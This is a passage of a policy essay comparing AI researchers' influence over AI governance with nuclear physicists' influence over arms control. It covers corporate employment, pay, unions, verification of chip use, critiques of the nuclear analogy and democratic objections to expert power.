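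## Whether AI researchers are placed as the physicists were

Nobody can run an experiment on a treaty, so people who hope that AI researchers will help to bring one about usually argue from the nuclear precedent. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) takes from the Manhattan Project the lesson that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a profound responsibility. The argument behind such hopes has two premises and a conclusion:

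1. Physicists influenced nuclear policy because they worked under certain conditions.
2. AI researchers work under the same conditions.
3. AI researchers can therefore influence AI policy to a similar degree.

Even if both premises were true, they would support only a modest conclusion, because the physicists helped to shape several treaties but never stopped a government from building a weapon it was determined to have. The claim that AI researchers face the same conditions is also doubtful, though not all the differences count against them. Wartime secrecy, for example, held the physicists back.

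### Employers and money

The physicists had to persuade the government that employed them or gave them access to its secrets. That government could forbid them to speak and end their careers as advisers. Most leading AI researchers work for companies, which have less power over them, as Evan Hubinger's public doubts about his own employer suggest. But Belfield notes that non-disclosure agreements limit what technology workers can say, even after they leave.

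A company is a worse employer than a state, though, for a researcher who wants a law or a treaty. Velikhov persuaded Gorbachev, who could sign an agreement. A researcher who persuades a chief executive gets a company policy, which the company can later drop. Google dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons less than seven years after making it.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes were, and that huge sums of money might compromise some of them. The physicists at Los Alamos drew salaries and had no ownership stake in the bomb. Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026)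 reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public, and that Dario Amodei has worried about people joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

A researcher can prove their sincerity by giving up a fortune, as Jacob Coxon did, but in most other ways the money weakens AI researchers' position. The professors who refused Star Wars grants in 1985 still had their university salaries, and AI companies have been hiring professors like them away from universities.

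The money invested in AI also gives governments a reason not to listen to researchers. Tooze (2026) argues in *Against historic normalization* that the AI race differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. The difference is smaller in later decades, when arms companies and the armed services had a large stake in new weapons and governments still agreed to limit some of them. But no missile treaty threatened investors with losses as large as those a halt to AI might cause.

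### Scarce knowledge

Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Leo Szilard urged his fellow physicists to keep their research on fission secret, hoping they could control the knowledge itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a 2015 study by Katja Grace, found that Szilard's efforts had "at best limited or ambiguous success". Another, by Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that even an AI laboratory guarded like Los Alamos would keep only a short lead over its rivals, leaving it little time to work on safety once it was close to a very powerful system.

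AI researchers have even less chance of withholding what they know, because they have published many of their methods and companies have released many models for anyone to download. But people inside the leading companies know what the unreleased models can do, so like the Chicago scientists of June 1945, they can see the danger before the public can. Unlike those scientists, they can also tell the public about it. Their knowledge is therefore more useful for warning people than for enforcing a boycott.

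### Belfield's two sources of power

In 2020, before ChatGPT's release, Belfield made the most careful case for AI researchers' influence. He argued that they had power as an epistemic community whose advice officials wanted and as workers whom companies could not easily replace.

He assessed the epistemic community against the conditions Cross had collected. The issues were new and uncertain, and the public had begun to notice them. Researchers could reach senior officials and executives, and had joined the debate early enough to shape its terms. They had good data on matters such as bias in AI systems. They also seemed more united than those who wanted to play down the problems.

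Belfield used labour economics to assess the workers' bargaining power. A technology company's products need constant upkeep, so its managers cannot simply wait out a dispute. Skilled replacements were hard to find, as estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Many workers were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general. But he thought the lack of unions weakened the workers' position, and he warned that universities were training many more specialists.

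Belfield also described AI staff as a "veto player", meaning a group that must agree before a change can happen. At the time, few American AI organisations researched autonomous weapons for the US government. He thought that could change on a large scale only if the government, managers and employees all agreed.

The veto has proved weak against military work in general, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all accepted Pentagon contracts in 2025. Tech workers have also lost leverage recently, "especially because of AI", according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). The highest-paid researchers still have plenty of leverage, as Meta's offer shows, but they also have the most to lose by using it.

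Even the researchers who have bargaining power may not keep it for long. Lermen (2026) cites a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that a fully automated research system will exist by 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that AI research with no human involvement would happen by the end of that year. Axios reports that some researchers already worry about losing their bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. If these forecasts are right, a mass refusal to build more powerful systems would lose its force at about the time researchers had most reason to try it. The physicists never faced this problem, because the weapons they built could not take over their research.

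Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that Google DeepMind's London staff would soon vote on a union to negotiate for 1,200 people. The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that lets armies automate killing. A union would provide the formal bargaining that Belfield found missing. The right to refuse would let individuals act on their consciences, but it would stop a project only if too few others were willing to do the work.

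### Maas's doubt about agreement

In his 2019 article *How viable is international arms control for military AI?*, Matthijs Maas argued from nuclear history that an organised community of experts can set arms control in motion. According to Belfield, however, Maas was among those who doubted that experts on military AI were coherent enough to do what the American experts had done for the ABM Treaty. Belfield conceded that the AI experts had not achieved a ban on autonomous weapons, but replied that they had put the issue firmly on the international agenda and that their campaign closely resembled those against landmines and cluster munitions at the same stage.

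Events since have mostly supported Maas. Demis Hassabis signed letters against autonomous weapons and later defended Google's decision to drop its promise on AI weapons. Fei-Fei Li opposed the California bill that Hinton and Bengio supported. In surveys, AI experts disagree about how serious the catastrophic risks are. The physicists were divided too, but the group behind the ABM Treaty shared a theory of stability. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean for AI.

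The failure in Geneva in November 2026 is weaker evidence for Maas than it looks, because the United States and Russia would probably have blocked the proposal even if every AI researcher had agreed. Belfield's point about the agenda has held up, since a clear majority of countries now want to negotiate.

Some researchers have also begun to make more specific demands, such as the October 2026 proposal for international standards on containing models that can hack. Turning a demand into a treaty requires people willing to do dull work. Vignard (2018), in *Manifestos and open letters*, argued that "statements of alarm are not enough" and that the Geneva talks needed more scientists and company representatives.

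### A public demonstration of harm

One difference between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), is that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths". The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, March 2026) reported that participants in its discussions said the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons were certain and fairly well understood, while the risks of AI were uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life.

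This is a serious disadvantage for AI researchers when they warn of extinction. Nobody has seen an AI system take over a country, and if the public did see it happen, they might be unable to do much about it. The disadvantage is smaller when researchers warn about hacking, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already broken into real computer systems.

Several works in Hatz's review contrast the disagreement over AI with a unified response to Hiroshima. This contrast makes 1945 sound more hopeful than it was. The measurable harm from fallout later did more for arms control than Hiroshima did. AI researchers may therefore need a run of smaller, clearly recorded failures rather than a disaster as terrible as Hiroshima, but some of the worst failures so far have happened inside companies that would rather not publicise them.

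### Scientists in the rival country

AI researchers are better placed than the physicists were to talk with colleagues in a rival country. Bohr could not contact Soviet colleagues about the bomb in 1944, and the Pugwash conferences began eight years after the first Soviet nuclear test. American and Chinese AI scientists have met regularly since 2023.

AI researchers' talks may get harder as they become more practical. Hatz reports a study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that countries could share complex safety technology only if they worked closely and had considerable trust in each other, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Scientists can agree on red lines without revealing much, but a Chinese laboratory that wanted help containing a dangerous model might have to explain how the model worked.

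Contact also helps only if a leader will listen. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, and there is no public evidence that any of the Chinese scientists is as close to Xi Jinping as Velikhov was to Gorbachev.

### Something for inspectors to count

Nuclear inspectors could count missiles and weigh uranium, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy without leaving a trace an inspector could find. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI is digital and is developed in small laboratories and computing clusters, while nuclear weapons need extensive physical infrastructure.

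*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines more than fifty years of nuclear verification, covering over a dozen agreements. It identifies computer chips as the AI equivalent of uranium and focuses on possible rules for AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. According to Hatz, Baker concludes that verification could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided that inspectors concentrate on things like chips and somebody develops the methods in advance.

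AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* disagrees, arguing that AI has no inputs that some countries can keep from others. Baker's case is stronger for training the largest models, because few companies make the necessary chips. But Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, strongly support controlling chips and still admit two problems. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and hardware controls may not contain a trained model once somebody releases it. Researchers may also learn to train an equally capable model with fewer chips, and negotiators would then have to keep lowering the limit.

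AI researchers are worse off than the physicists were on verification, but they can improve their position by designing methods for checking what a data centre is doing. Physicists took nearly thirty years to show convincingly that underground nuclear tests could be detected.

### Critics of the analogy

Many critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. AI Frontiers objects that AI has far wider uses, that its strategic effects come gradually, and that the analogy raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models. Tooze distrusts the comparison because it is comforting, since people who make it know that the world survived the nuclear arms race.

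Hatz defends the nuclear analogy. Her review found that scholars often use it in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, use the plans of 1946 to make bold proposals easier to discuss, and identify mistakes to avoid, such as offering a rival a plan that would lock in one's own lead.

This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not support the argument about scientists' influence. Predicting that AI researchers will succeed because physicists did is justified only if the two groups' circumstances are alike in the ways that mattered. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so she mostly read people who had already found the comparison useful.

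Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the analogy is misdirecting American policy. She notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Researchers who want restraint mention the bomb to remind officials of the danger, but an official may think instead of a secret project that succeeded and gave the United States a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons.

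Gibbons does find one comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would come later and less directly, when people misuse the model. Such concentrated power has the same advantage and drawback for a researcher inside the company as it had for Soviet scientists.

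### Can people who profit from AI warn about it?

Some critics think that AI companies' warnings are a form of marketing, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The suspicion is reasonable when the speaker is a chief executive such as Sam Altman, whose company opposed California's first safety bill. It fits badly with Bengio, who has spent his career mainly in universities, Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out, and Coxon, who gave up shares. A self-interested warning can also be true. McNamara, who worries about the influence of money, still credits experts with helping to bring about Biden's binding rules of October 2023.

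In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) uses Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to explore why people who think AI might kill everyone keep building it. Tallarita finds that the physicists gave similar reasons for building the bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, wrote that an atomic bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They still recommended building one, because Germany might be doing the same and only the threat of retaliation could protect Britain. James Chadwick realised in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable and began taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later. He nevertheless became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project in 1943.

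Frisch, Peierls and Chadwick sincerely dreaded the bomb and went on building it, so continuing to work on AI does not prove that a researcher's warnings are insincere. The researcher may still be wrong to continue, since nearly all the physicists stayed even after their fear of a German bomb had proved groundless. Many AI researchers say they stay to make the technology safer. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that gives some reason to doubt that staying has this effect. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner.

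Building bombs did not prevent physicists from gaining authority. Hans Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb and later became one of the most effective critics of missile defence. But he was criticising a system that other people wanted to build. AI researchers who warn about their own company's next model are more like Szilard and the Chicago petitioners, who failed to influence the use of the bomb they had helped build.

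Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, it will very probably be built, partly for the same reasons the bomb was. That is a lot to infer from one project that went ahead, especially since Gorbachev decided not to build a Soviet version of Star Wars, the US missile defense program.

### Who should decide

A believer in democracy might object that knowing how to train a model doesn't give researchers a special right to decide what a country does with it. That decision involves weighing new medicines against the risk of disaster, and the danger of AI against the danger of falling behind China. Researchers have no particular skill in this, and nobody elected them. Many physicists thought the same about themselves. Bohr told Churchill that responsibility lay with statesmen alone, and Smyth wrote his history of the bomb project so that citizens could decide wisely.

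The objection is sound against rule by experts, but scientists who only give a warning leave the decision to others. Smyth's reasoning supports speaking out, since voters cannot weigh a danger that only a company's staff know about. Most of what AI researchers have asked for would also give elected governments more power over AI. The 2025 statement on superintelligence came a little closer to rule by experts, because its terms for lifting the proposed ban would give scientists a veto, although the public would have one too.

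Anyone may decline a job for reasons of conscience, but refusing to work is harder to defend on democratic grounds when enough people do it. If Belfield had been right about the veto, a few thousand well-paid employees could have blocked a military policy that an elected government had chosen. In practice, the refusals did not stop the policy.

The objection also assumes that the public now makes these decisions. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with letting the president alone decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and that some members of Congress want to limit that power. The unelected heads of AI companies decide what to release. If their researchers kept quiet, the executives would still decide, and the public would know less about the risks the companies were taking.
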